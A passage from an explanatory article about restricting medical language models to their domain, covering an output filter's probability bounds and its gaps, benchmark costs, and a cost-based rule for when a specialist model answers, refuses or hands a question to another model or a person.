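where k sets how lenient the filter is. If VALID rejects the answer, the capable model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer. It follows that the system gives the answer y with a probability of at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The limit does not depend on the prompt, so no rewording can raise the probability above it. For a 20-token answer, with k = 3 and a single attempt, the limit is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, if the guide gives each token a probability of 10%. If the answer is about contract law and the guide gives each token a probability of 1%, the limit is 0.08²⁰, or about 1 in 10²².

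In their medical test, Emde and colleagues used a guide model of 184 million parameters to filter answers from Llama 3 8B. Without the filter, Llama scored 73.4% on a set of biomedical questions. The score fell to 66.7% when the filter limited the probability of every non-medical answer in the test data to at most 1 in 100,000, because it also rejected some correct medical answers. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

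The guarantee applies to each answer separately, so it does not limit how often the model leaves its field overall. Emde and colleagues suggest that a system with ten requests a second could keep a particular unwanted answer to about one a year with a limit near 1 in a billion. But if a million answers about contracts each had that probability, the system could give answers from that group about 860 times a day without breaking any of the limits. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total because there are too many possible answers.

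The filter is also a poor fit for cross-domain questions. A correct answer about sharing a head scan has to contain some law, to which a guide trained on medicine would assign a low probability, so VALID may reject the answer because it combines the two fields. And since the guide isn't given the question, a short wrong answer can pass. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer when the question is about tax reports but not when it is about showers.

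### When to pass a question on

Whether a specialist should attempt a cross-domain question depends on how likely it is to be right and on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and a refusal is worth 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being right, p, satisfies

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a mistake about patient data does four times as much harm as a right answer does good. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model is right more than 80% of the time. A specialist that gets both the medical and the legal part right in only 57% of cases should therefore refuse, while a base model that does so in 81% is just accurate enough to answer. If a lawyer will check the reply anyway, a mistake might do only half as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold then drops to 33%, so even the specialist should answer.

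Passing the question to another model, or to a person, with a chance q of being right is better than attempting it if

(q − p) × (1 + c) > d

where d is the cost of the delay and any fee. In the example with costly mistakes, passing the question from the specialist to the base model is worth 0.24 × 5, or 1.2 times the value of a right answer. This should easily cover the cost of running a second model.

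But the system first has to recognise which questions need knowledge from another field. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions to a medical model also need law. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the purely medical questions would flag 40 questions that need law and 95 that don't, and would miss the other 10. Most of the questions it passed on would therefore be purely medical. Needless refusals also make a product less useful, which may have counted against UpToDate Expert AI.

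A specialised model may fail to recognise when it lacks the knowledge a question needs. Seven of the ten medical models that Dada and colleagues tested on long records had become worse at recognising that a record did not contain an answer, and recognising that a question needs law is probably harder. A medical model that has never learned the legal rule on scans may still answer confidently. Its confidence therefore doesn't indicate whether it should pass the question on, so a general model or a person should make that decision.

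A hospital can avoid some of these decisions by using specialised models only where the task is known in advance, such as filling in a fixed form from every discharge letter. It can send questions that staff type in their own words to the best general model it can run. That costs more per question, but the system no longer has to infer from the word "scan" whether a doctor's question needs a radiology model, a legal model or both.
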